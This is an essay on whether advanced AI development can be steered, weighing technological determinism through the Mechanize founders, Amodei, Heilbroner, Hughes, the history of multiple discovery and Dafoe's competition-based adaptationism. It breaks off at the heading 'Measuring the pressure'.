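# Can the development of advanced AI be steered? The case for and against technological determinism

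## What people dispute when they ask whether AI can be steered

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops by a logic largely independent of human choice, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. Scholars have argued over these claims since the nineteenth century, mostly about mills, railways and power stations. The same argument now extends to artificial intelligence, where it matters in practice because some people want to steer AI and others think nobody can. Steering AI means changing whether, when, in what form or in what order people build it, or how they use it.

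Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use two metaphors for the disagreement in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They reject the idea that humanity is like a ship's captain who charts a course, avoids the storms and picks the port. They compare it instead to a stream running down into a valley. In their view, people can ban one technology or push hard on another, but these efforts are only barriers that make the stream reach the valley floor a little later.

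If humanity steers technology as a captain steers a ship, a law, a treaty or a research programme can change where things end up, but if it follows a set course like a stream, the same efforts can at most delay the outcome. Barnett and colleagues would rather hurry, because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great abundance, which delay would postpone. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or leave it to others.

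Both pictures are too simple, though. Even if people cannot prevent advanced AI from eventually being developed, they may still be able to influence when it arrives, which path its development takes and who benefits along the way.

### Four questions

Asking whether people can steer a technology runs four questions together. The nuclear reactor shows how far apart they are.

- Whether: does anyone build a reactor at all?
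- When: do the first ones run in the 1940s, or a generation later?
- In what form or order: does water cool the core, or gas, or liquid metal? Does the power station come before the bomb or after it?
- How people use it: does a country get most of its electricity from reactors, or regulate them until hardly anyone builds a new one?

Someone can think the nuclear reactor was inevitable once physicists understood fission, and still think the choice of cooling system was open. That choice does seem to have been open. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), the historian Thomas Hughes recounts that engineers on the American wartime bomb project mostly favoured gas, while the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth and his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner recommended water, which the project chose.

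Each question concerns a different kind of policy: preventing a technology, delaying it, changing its form or order, or governing its use. Evidence about one is a poor guide to the others. A ban that held for ten years and then collapsed failed to prevent the technology but did delay it, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite such cases without saying whether they mean prevention or delay. Barnett and colleagues distinguish the questions fairly clearly. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever it chooses now, but they allow that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible.

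### A determinist about one question only

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave different answers in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Understanding his answers requires knowing roughly how companies build AI systems.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a company picks a network design (usually a variant of the Transformer), gathers an enormous amount of text and other data, and runs an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts the data well. The model then trains further by attempting tasks that people or programs grade. Training and running AI models takes computing power, called compute, which in practice means very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Few companies can afford this. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly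 available models, and a few Chinese developers are some months behind.

Nobody designs the mechanisms that end up inside an AI model. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, says such systems are grown more than they are built. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside them.

Amodei writes that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He is as firm as Mechanize that advanced AI will be developed, calling the technology's progress "inexorable" and saying no one can stop the forces behind it. But he thinks people can change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of how they bring AI into society.

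He wants reliable interpretability to arrive before overwhelmingly powerful AI, but his own estimates suggested the reverse order. He thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while reliable interpretability was five to ten years away. He therefore called for more research to make interpretability arrive sooner.

Amodei takes a middle position on timing. He argued that American export controls on chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before going further. Without the lead, he expected rivalry between the United States and China to make any slowdown practically impossible. So in his view, whether anyone can delay AI depends on an earlier choice about export controls.

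He and the Mechanize founders agree that advanced AI is coming but disagree about order. They run companies that would lose a great deal if societies decided to stop developing it, which is a reason to examine their shared claim closely.

### What "technological determinism" has meant

The modern argument goes back to Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Scholars still dispute whether he meant this as a general theory of history. Read literally, the line makes machinery the cause of the social order but does not explain where the machinery came from.

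In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner asked whether technology evolves in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society. Historians of technology still treat the essay as the classic statement of both questions.

Heilbroner cautiously argued that technologies develop in a necessary order. He noted that inventors often hit on the same thing at the same time, that technology seldom leaps, and that its general direction had always seemed predictable to him. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. He reasoned that an age can apply only what it knows and build only what its workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria devised a steam engine in antiquity, but as an expensive toy. An engine that did useful work had to wait for people who could cast large iron cylinders accurately,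 and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner did not call any of this proof, and he conceded that it is easy to look back at a sequence of inventions and wrongly assume it was inevitable.

Heilbroner defended the social half of Marx's claim less fully. Machinery requires a certain workforce and kind of supervision. Craftsmen could work at home at varying hours, but a steam-driven factory needed everyone on site while the machines were running. Yet the Soviet Union, which called itself socialist, had much the same industrial base as the capitalist countries. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He called this weaker view "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James.

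Two other points in the essay matter more for steering than its famous question. Heilbroner held that the rewards a society offers influence where technology advances. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country. They succeeded in the United States, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition. He also treated determinism as the problem of a particular period, in which societies had unleashed technical change but had only rudimentary means of controlling it. He wrote that it would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. On this account, whether determinism is true can change from one century to the next, depending partly on the institutions people build.

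Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx reprinted Heilbroner's essay among the thirteen in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the volume that gave the field its usual contrast between hard and soft determinism. A hard determinist holds that once a technology enters a society, its further development and its effects necessarily follow. A soft determinist thinks technology is one powerful cause among others, and that the social setting affects whether people adopt it, how they use it and therefore how it affects them. The Mechanize founders sit near the hard end, but their position is mixed, because they think physical constraints and economic incentives together drive technological development, and economic incentives are already facts about a society.

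In his chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber complained that people use "technological determinism" to mean three different things. In what he called the normative sense, a society uses technical standards such as efficiency and productivity to decide matters it ought to decide on ethical or political grounds. In the nomological sense, technology causes social outcomes in a law-like way, whatever people think or want. In the third sense, that of unintended consequences, people can't control technology because they can't foresee its effects.

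Bimber argued that only the nomological sense is both technological and deterministic. This seems right, because a society that makes decisions on the basis of efficiency has chosen to do so and could reverse that choice, and an effect that nobody foresaw may have been avoidable. He also concluded that a nomological theory of history would be implausible, and advised against using the word "determinism".

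People haven't dropped it, and his distinctions are useful for AI. Only nomological determinism rules out steering in principle. The other two kinds describe ways steering goes wrong, because the people steering care about the wrong thing or cannot see far enough ahead.

### Technological momentum

Hughes, who contributed to the same volume, offered a middle position. Social constructivists hold that the interests and interpretations of social groups determine what form a technology takes. Hughes thought their view described young technical systems well, while determinism described mature ones. He used the term "technological momentum" for the way a system is easy to shape while small but becomes harder to shape as it grows.

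A technological system's momentum comes from institutions and people as well as hardware. In *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, Hirsh and Sovacool trace how the American electricity system gained their support. In 1892 Chicago had twenty competing suppliers. By 1907 Samuel Insull had merged them into a near-monopoly built on large steam turbines, which produced cheaper power as they got bigger. Insull welcomed state regulation because it made his monopoly legitimate and his borrowing cheaper. By 1970 many people had reasons to keep the system as it was. Banks profited from lending to the industry, universities had set up degrees to staff it, and customers had seen the price of a kilowatt-hour fall from about 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents, in 2004 money.

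Even so, the system changed course. Turbines stopped improving in the 1960s and 1970s, the energy crisis of 1973 raised fuel costs, and an obscure section of a law Congress passed in 1978 encouraged small plants and renewable sources. Independent producers began to sell power at competitive prices. Hirsh and Sovacool credit the law with prompting work that cut the cost of solar power by about 70 per cent between 1980 and 1995. They therefore insist that momentum differs from determinism. Hughes himself thought that a mixture of "contingency, catastrophe and conversion" could alter momentum.

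The case supports the claim that a law can change the direction of a mature system. It is weaker evidence that people can steer one, because Congress did not intend most of what followed and the old system was already in trouble when the law passed.

It is also hard to say how old AI is in Hughes's sense. The training methods are recent and only a few companies use them at the largest scale, which suggests a young system. But those companies depend on long-established chip factories and power grids, and investors, governments and a very large number of users now have a stake in what they make. Hughes gave no way to measure when a system becomes hard to change, so his theory offers a reason to act early but does not show whether AI is still at an early stage.

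### Determinism, physics and fatalism

Determinism in physics is the much broader thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state, including every human decision. It gives technology no special role. A person can accept it and still think that governments have enormous influence over AI, since their decisions would be among the causes of how AI develops.

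A technological determinist does not need physical determinism to be true, either. The details of history might be completely random while the large outcome stays the same, just as a stream can be certain to reach the valley even though nobody can predict the path of a single drop.

Fatalism is different from determinism. The blog essay *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* reduces determinism to "if x, then y", meaning that x must lead to y. A fatalist thinks y will happen with or without x, so nothing anyone does makes a difference. People easily mistake one for the other. A traffic planner can forecast a jam on Friday evening with near certainty, but the jam happens because thousands of people decide to drive home. If they all decided to stay at work, there would be no jam, so the forecast holds because of their choices.

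A forecast that companies will automate most jobs is also a forecast about people's choices, because economic incentives only have effects through people who decide to invest, hire and build. Barnett and colleagues sound like fatalists when they write that technology will take its course "regardless of what choices we make now", but their argument supports only the narrower claim that if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. That may well be true of each actor alone, but it doesn't show that all of them together couldn't hold back, just as one driver's inability to prevent a traffic jam doesn't show that all the drivers together couldn't prevent it. Whether they could ever agree to hold back is a question about coordination, and it is harder to answer than the picture of the stream suggests.

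### Who accepts the label

People mostly use "determinist" to describe their opponents. Hughes wrote in 1991 that historians of technology had given up the "deterministic simplicities" by about 1980, and he attributed the crude form of the doctrine to "vulgar Marxism" and to engineering schools. The label is still pejorative in the argument about AI. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects "total technological determinism" in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize founders. He defends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

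The Mechanize founders accept the label indirectly, since the word appears in their essay's web address but not in its text. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, accepts it outright and draws a gloomier conclusion, saying that "my technodeterminism is exactly why I'm concerned" about AI. It argues that if governments no longer need their citizens' labour, citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power they had left, and that neither would be reliable.

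## The view that technology develops in a fixed order

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions come in a roughly fixed order because the technology tree is "discovered, not forged". A technology tree is a network of inventions in which each depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before someone had learned to generate it.

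Hardly anyone denies that some inventions require others, but these dependencies only fix the order of an invention and its own prerequisites. They leave open the order of inventions on separate branches. If invention B needs A, and D needs C, the four can still arrive in six different sequences. With hundreds of inventions, the number of possible sequences is astronomical. Drago accepts that most technologies depend on earlier ones, but points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields.

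So Barnett and colleagues need a further premise, that people invent most things soon after they become possible. As evidence, they point out that inventors who have never heard of each other often invent the same thing at nearly the same time, and that societies with no contact develop the same basic technologies.

### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery means that two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through the mixture. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines in March and April 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for nearly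 the same telephone. Bell's application was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth, which is partly why people remember Bell as the inventor.

Sociologists have collected cases like these for a century. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including aluminium, the telephone, calculus, oxygen, natural selection and the steamboat.

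The American sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that discoveries with a single discoverer are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose results stayed unknown after his death until other scientists rediscovered them. Merton thought many discoveries have only one name attached because news of the first success stops everyone else. He also argued that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would make little sense if nobody else were close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

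Merton attached conditions to his claim, though. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Social needs, developments inside the science, or both can draw their attention.

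The condition about attention matters a great deal for steering because, on Merton's own account, anyone who can redirect enough researchers' attention can change what they discover, or at least when. Hall and Héroult worked separately, but they drew on the same stock of chemistry and lived in economies that wanted cheap metal. Their coincidence is good evidence that someone was going to find the process around that time, given the knowledge and the incentive, but it doesn't show that the incentive had to exist. Barnett and colleagues would presumably answer that economic incentives also direct attention, but then much of their case depends on economic pressure and not on the tree.

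### What chance would produce

A long list of multiples can't establish inevitability by itself, because luck produces coincidences too. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested modelling them with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of doing it. If a possible discovery has λ independent discoverers on average, the share of discoveries with exactly k of them is

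$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The table gives the results for four averages.

| Average number of discoverers | Nobody makes the discovery | One person does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 36% | 34% |
| 1.7 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| 3.0 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

If people make each possible discovery once on average, about a quarter of possible discoveries are multiples, meaning that two or more people make them independently. That is enough to fill a very long list, yet people still miss more than a third of what they could have found. A determinist needs a higher average, such as three, at which people miss only one discovery in twenty.

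About 90 of the 148 entries in Ogburn and Thomas's list have two discoverers, and about 35 have three. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triples divided by the number of pairs equals a third of the average, so the average number of discoverers per discovery is about 1.2. A fit that also uses the larger entries, up to the nine claimants for the telescope, gives about 1.7. Those averages mean that people missed somewhere between 18 and 30 per cent of the discoveries open to them.

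The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton did more careful work on this question, which he summarises in *Select Publication Abstracts*. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in Merton's data and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely, that progress is therefore "to a large measure indeterminate", and that luck plays too big a part for either social determinism or the "great genius" theory to hold up. A year later he tested chance, genius and the spirit of the times against data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the times. In a later book he argues that discovery works by chance combinations of ideas, a process that logic, genius and the spirit of the times mainly help or limit.

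The estimated share of discoveries that people missed is a problem for anyone who concludes directly from the invention of the telephone that technologies are inevitable, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that technology could have developed differently. Nobody can observe missed discoveries, so their share is estimated by extending a curve backwards from the multiples (discoveries made independently more than once), on the assumption that every discovery had the same chance of being made. If some were nearly certain and others nearly hopeless, the true share could be quite different.

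The model supports uncertainty about when an invention arrives much better than uncertainty about whether it ever does. If the chance that someone makes a discovery stays at a rate r per year, the chance that it is still unmade after t years is $e^{-rt}$, which shrinks towards zero, so people would find nearly everything given enough time.

Uncertainty about timing still counts against a fixed order, because it makes the order of inventions on separate branches partly a matter of luck, even if all of them eventually arrive. If two unrelated inventions become possible in the same year and have the same chance of being made each year, either is equally likely to come first. If one has three times the chance of the other, it comes first three times out of four.

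### How much backup science has

Ogburn and Thomas went looking for multiples, so their list can't show how common multiples are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers studies that count multiples across a whole field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, most said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. That suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publication, independent teams overlapped on 2.9 per cent of proteins. The figure was far lower for US patents. Between 1998 and 2014, officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02 per cent.

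Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly what would have happened if a discoverer had given up. For a typical paper, if the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2 to 3 per cent each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent.

But a typical paper isn't very important, and important problems attract more researchers. In the protein data, the most popular cluster of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the chance that someone else finds an idea is 10 per cent a year, the chance that it stays missing for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology have plenty of researchers who could make the same discovery, while the minor branches have few. He thinks the ideas most easily lost are those whose importance nobody sees beforehand, because few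 people work on them.

That distinction seems right, and AI has examples of both kinds. Several rich companies are openly pursuing more capable general-purpose systems, so if one gave up, others would very probably carry on. But there may be nobody else to continue work on a particular training method or safety technique if its developers stop, especially if few people expect it to matter.

War and politics have also cut scientists off from one another, creating something close to an experiment on whether discoveries come in a fixed order. The First World War split scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. If the next steps in science had been fixed, the two camps should have kept working on much the same things, but the titles of their papers grew less alike each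 year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematics diverged for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

These cases count against a fixed sequence of individual results, but Clancy doesn't claim that isolation sent whole sciences in different directions. The opening of Soviet mathematics had no obvious dramatic effect on the quality of mathematics elsewhere, perhaps because the biggest ideas had crossed the border anyway or because both sides had found them.

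### Societies without contact

The longest separation was between the Old World and the Americas. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec society had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Even so, both had irrigated and terraced farming, cities on street grids, dyed cotton cloth, currency and monumental stone buildings. Both also had a monarch, a nobility, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer from this and similar cases that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution.

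The similarities are striking, particularly farming and the state, which people on both sides of the Atlantic developed separately. But the comparison is a weak test of whether technology develops in a fixed order, because it covers only two independent histories and its authors chose the features after knowing that both societies had them. Someone could list just as many differences, starting with ocean-going ships and guns. Including more Old World civilisations adds less evidence than it seems to, because they borrowed from one another. Barnett and colleagues, for example, include the wheel among the things that different civilisations developed independently, but Ogburn thought it was very probably invented only once.

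Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and Maya, put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. They had roads that would have suited carts, according to a popular account he quotes. The Maya built raised limestone causeways, often ten or twelve feet wide, and one ran almost straight for over sixty miles.

The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no large domestic animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or pulled handcarts, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods but never to pull anything. The llama example is weak evidence about the Aztecs, because llamas lived in the Andes. The handcart argument is stronger, but wheels are less useful without animals, and the best answer to a transport problem may have been different there.

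The toys also help the determinist a little, because they show that people on both sides of the Atlantic had the idea of the wheel, though they did not converge on using it. But the case counts against a fixed order. By the account Drago quotes, the Maya had a more accurate calendar than Europeans did but no carts, while Europeans had used carts for thousands of years, so the two histories went through those steps in different sequences.

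Drago's other examples are inventions that people made and then lost. Greeks in the second century BC built a geared computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Romans made an extremely durable concrete whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can reply that these inventions were lost because the workshops, customers and governments behind them collapsed, not because anyone chose to give them up. That is probably true, and it lets the determinist maintain that conditions matter more than choices. But the determinist must then accept that a technology can appear and vanish for over a thousand years, which does not fit the view that inventions arrive in order as soon as they become possible.

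### The computing window

The argument from prerequisites is more precise for AI than for most technologies, because one prerequisite, compute, is measurable. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that the compute needed to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022, which Barnett and colleagues take as a case of invention following quickly once the conditions exist.

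Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, set out a fuller version of the argument in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The essential ideas behind neural networks are old, including gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's numbers during training. Dafoe argued that these ideas could not have much effect until computing became cheap, so the breakthroughs could not have come much earlier. He argued that they were also unlikely to come much later, because once computing is very cheap, any PhD student can experiment, and sooner or later someone tries the right thing and notices how useful it is.

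The claim that this window has an early limit is convincing, since no amount of enthusiasm in 1980 would have produced GPT-4. But the limit isn't exact, because it depends on how much someone will spend as well as on the price of chips. A government willing to pay ten times as much could have started sooner.

The late edge of the window is much vaguer. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. The cost of that run would take ten halvings, or 25 years, to fall to about $100,000, which a university laboratory might be able to afford. Researchers can often test an idea in far smaller experiments, so the real delay could be much shorter. But the argument doesn't include an estimate of that delay. The window might be five years wide or 25, which leaves a lot of room for decisions about timing.

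A single well-timed model also can't show how wide the window is. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 because its managers had raised the money and decided to spend it on a very large model. If they had decided otherwise, a rival might have trained a similar model one year later or five, and the Nvidia figures don't show which.

The argument also takes the falling price of computing as given, but chips get cheaper because companies and governments spend enormous sums improving them. Dafoe mentioned Moore's law, the long and regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as one of the large trends that individual choices do not seem to affect. That growth, however, happened when nearly everyone involved wanted chips to improve.

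### What would count against the thesis

Drago charges that the thesis is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. If a society lacks some technology, defenders of the thesis can say that not enough time has passed. They can point out that Mexico City has cars today and that modern researchers eventually worked out Roman concrete. Drago also notices that the claim gets narrower as the Mechanize essay goes on. The essay first claims that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place. Later, when it considers cases such as human cloning and nuclear power, it claims only that nobody can prevent technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. If people judge the size of the advantage by whether anyone built the technology, this narrower claim is true by definition.

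Drago is right about that way of defending the thesis, but its defenders could instead state in advance what the prerequisites are, how large an advantage they expect and how long the invention should take. If a technology then met the conditions and nobody built it for, say, fifty years, that would be evidence against the thesis. Barnett and colleagues come close to this with GPT-4, since they name a prerequisite and a date, but only after the event. They give no date for full automation, so its absence in any particular year can't refute them.

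The claim that technology develops in a fixed order is easier to test, and it has done rather badly in tests so far. It predicts that communities cut off from each other will make the same discoveries in roughly the same sequence. Scientists in the First World War, Soviet and American mathematicians, and the builders of Mesoamerica did not fit this prediction, at least in the details. The evidence on crowded research problems supports a more modest but still important claim, that people tend to find the big, obviously valuable things within a few decades of their becoming possible. This claim covers whether a technology arrives and roughly when, but leaves much of the order open.

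### Function and design

Much of the evidence for convergence concerns what a technology does rather than how it works. Barnett and colleagues cite the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately and both have a lens, an iris and a retina. But the designs differ in ways that matter to the animal. In a vertebrate, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot, while in an octopus they run behind. Insects have compound eyes, which work differently from both. Drago adds that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight, and that millions of species survive with very different equipment.

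Technologies vary in the same way. Hall and Héroult converged on the design as well as the function, even using the same mineral, presumably because there were few cheap chemical methods that would do the job. Writing served similar purposes in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica, but scribes used clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark paper, and their scripts worked differently. Barnett and colleagues attribute the variation to local materials, which explains the use of clay and bamboo fairly well but hardly explains the differences between the scripts. Inventors seem to converge less on a design when several workable designs cost about the same, as with the coolants that engineers could have chosen for nuclear reactors.

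Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that claims of path dependence, in which early events affect which outcome people finally reach, are probably overstated. He suspects that people would often have ended up with the technology that had the better balance of costs and benefits, even if they had first invested heavily in another. If he is right about AI, then cheap computing made it likely that people would build capable machines and that they would use neural networks to do it. Nobody has yet built a comparably capable general-purpose system in a very different way. This could be because neural networks are the only practical route, or because nearly all the money and talent has gone into them.

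## The view that competition forces adoption

The case for a fixed order of invention repeatedly relied on economic pressure to explain why people invent useful things soon after they become able to. Allan Dafoe puts that pressure at the centre of a separate theory, military–economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition selects which technologies and ways of living survive.

Critics of determinism like to point out that a technology only opens a door and forces nobody to walk through it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he agrees about the door, but that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His argument has four steps:

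1. A new technology appears, and each group can use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings wealth or military strength.
3. Sooner or later, that group puts pressure on the others through trade, threats or war.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to the group that has it.

On this view, competition can spread a technology even if nobody wants the result. Dafoe mentions evidence that the typical person's health and welfare fell after the invention of farming and stayed low for thousands of years, yet farming spread. An adaptationist would explain that farmers could feed far more people on the same land, so they came to outnumber the foragers around them.

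The theory is mainly about adoption. It implies that no society can do without a useful technology forever, though adoption can be long delayed. It predicts little about a technology's form unless one form makes its users stronger than another.

### Levels of selection

Dafoe thinks choices have to pass through several levels of selection. Psychology and local circumstances are at the bottom, then culture, then military and economic competition, and finally the natural environment. Two friends can invent a new kind of art in an afternoon, and whether they do depends only on their own ideas. But for it to spread everywhere, they need money and not too much opposition from other groups. The environment is at the top because a society can beat all its rivals and still collapse if it ruins the land it depends on. The higher levels act less often than the lower ones but can undo whatever the lower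 ones allowed.

Wars are rare, and most governments that modernise have not just lost one. Dafoe argues that competition still pushes them to modernise because people act on defeats they expect. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones there, instead of building plane after plane and watching them crash. In the same way, a government can imagine losing a war or a market and change course beforehand. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation.

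Vicarious selection makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a minister builds a railway because he fears invasion, one could attribute the railway to competition or to his beliefs about competition. Dafoe concedes that one could equally credit an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. The distinction matters a great deal for steering, because real competition continues whatever people think about it, but people can find out that they have exaggerated a threat.

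### Why close-up studies find choice

Dafoe started his PhD at Cornell, in a department known for social constructivism, where he learned that nobody serious believed in technological determinism. He came to think the disagreement was partly about scale. Scholars who study technology close up, looking at meetings, rival designs and abandoned prototypes, usually conclude that the outcome depended on people's decisions. Those who study whole economies over decades or centuries are much more likely to reach determinist conclusions. They see, for example, that Germany and Japan were back on their pre-war path of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War, despite the destruction.

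Dafoe illustrates this with an imaginary science of waves. One group of scientists shows that wind makes ripples, and another shows that thrown rocks do. Then someone who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead and lowest when it is on the horizon. The first two groups can see no way for the Moon to move water, so they wrongly dismiss the claim. Dafoe thinks historians of technology made the same mistake when they dismissed large-scale patterns, and he offers competition as the mechanism that explains those patterns, as gravity explains the tides.

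The analogy shows that a pattern can be real before anyone can explain it, but not that history contains patterns as reliable as the tides. Anyone can check the tides twice a day, while the history of technology has happened only once.

Large-scale trends are steady partly because they average over many people, so one person's unusual decision makes little difference. But only a handful of companies train frontier AI models. A close-up study of their decisions would cover most of the field, and over a few years there may be too few decision-makers for their differences to cancel out.

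### Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe uses Japan as an example of a society that went against competitive pressure. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, ruled a feudal society with the samurai at the top. In Dafoe's account, Japan had guns and cannon at the start of the period and then "uninvented" them. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how. This lasted roughly 200 years.

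Historians of Japan would not recognise much of this. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, traces the story to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, and reports that Japanese historians have rejected it as unsupported by the archives. The records show guns all over the countryside:

- In the main parts of one southern domain, Kumamoto, villagers owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641.
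- In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200.
- On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745. By 1836 the number of guns had risen to 586.

Villagers used the guns mostly against boar, deer and other animals. The famous weapons laws largely governed who could carry swords in public, which distinguished warriors from everyone else. People did show some restraint in how they used guns. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and in most uprisings villagers fired their guns only as signals.

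Gun technology did stagnate, however. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, by Japan's ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), the matchlock, which a gunner fires with a burning cord, remained the main firearm in Japan for more than three centuries while Western armies moved on to newer designs. Scholars disagree about the reason. The blogger lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Alexander Astroth's argument that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and that peace had not simply made them irrelevant. This overstates what happened to manufacture. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the shogunate restricted production in the seventeenth century, but gunsmiths in the town of Kunitomo went on making lighter barrels and better locks. The lord of Sendai, a rich northern domain, secretly sent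 craftsmen there to learn the trade and then set up a hidden gun works.

Japan did not give up the gun, so it is a poor example of a society that renounced a useful weapon. It may be a better example of Dafoe's mechanism than he realised. The country had very little war for over two centuries, so nobody needed better guns badly enough to overcome the restrictions, and gun technology barely advanced. Sendai's secret workshop is what an adaptationist would expect from a lord who could not be sure the peace would last.

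The second half of Dafoe's story holds up much better. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived to open Japan to trade, with steamships that could move against the wind. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of political struggle followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia in a major war.

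Perry's ships clearly ended Japan's freedom to ignore industrial technology, but competition did not dictate how Japan responded. China, which had lost a war to Britain in 1842, modernised much more slowly and gave up territory and control over its own trade. Adaptationism fits both outcomes because it predicts that a society will either adopt the technology or lose resources, but nobody could have used it in 1853 to predict which Japan would do.

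### The British electricity grid

Dafoe's other example comes from Thomas Hughes, the historian behind the idea of technological momentum. Britain at first made its electricity in many small stations under local control, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy. The arrangement lasted until it became too expensive and the First World War exposed its weakness. In 1926 Parliament created a public board to build a national grid. Dafoe mistakenly places the change in the Second World War in his 80,000 Hours interview.

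In Britain, the extra cost of keeping small, locally controlled power stations grew as large stations improved, and Parliament eventually decided that local control was no longer worth paying for. This kind of economic pressure is more typical of modern economies than Perry's threat of bombardment, and it leaves more room for choice, because a rich country can pay for an inefficient arrangement for a long time if enough people value it. Parliament also gave the job of building the grid to a public body, whereas Chicago had left it to Insull's private monopoly. Large connected systems were cheaper in both countries, but they could be publicly or privately owned.

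### Measuring the pressure

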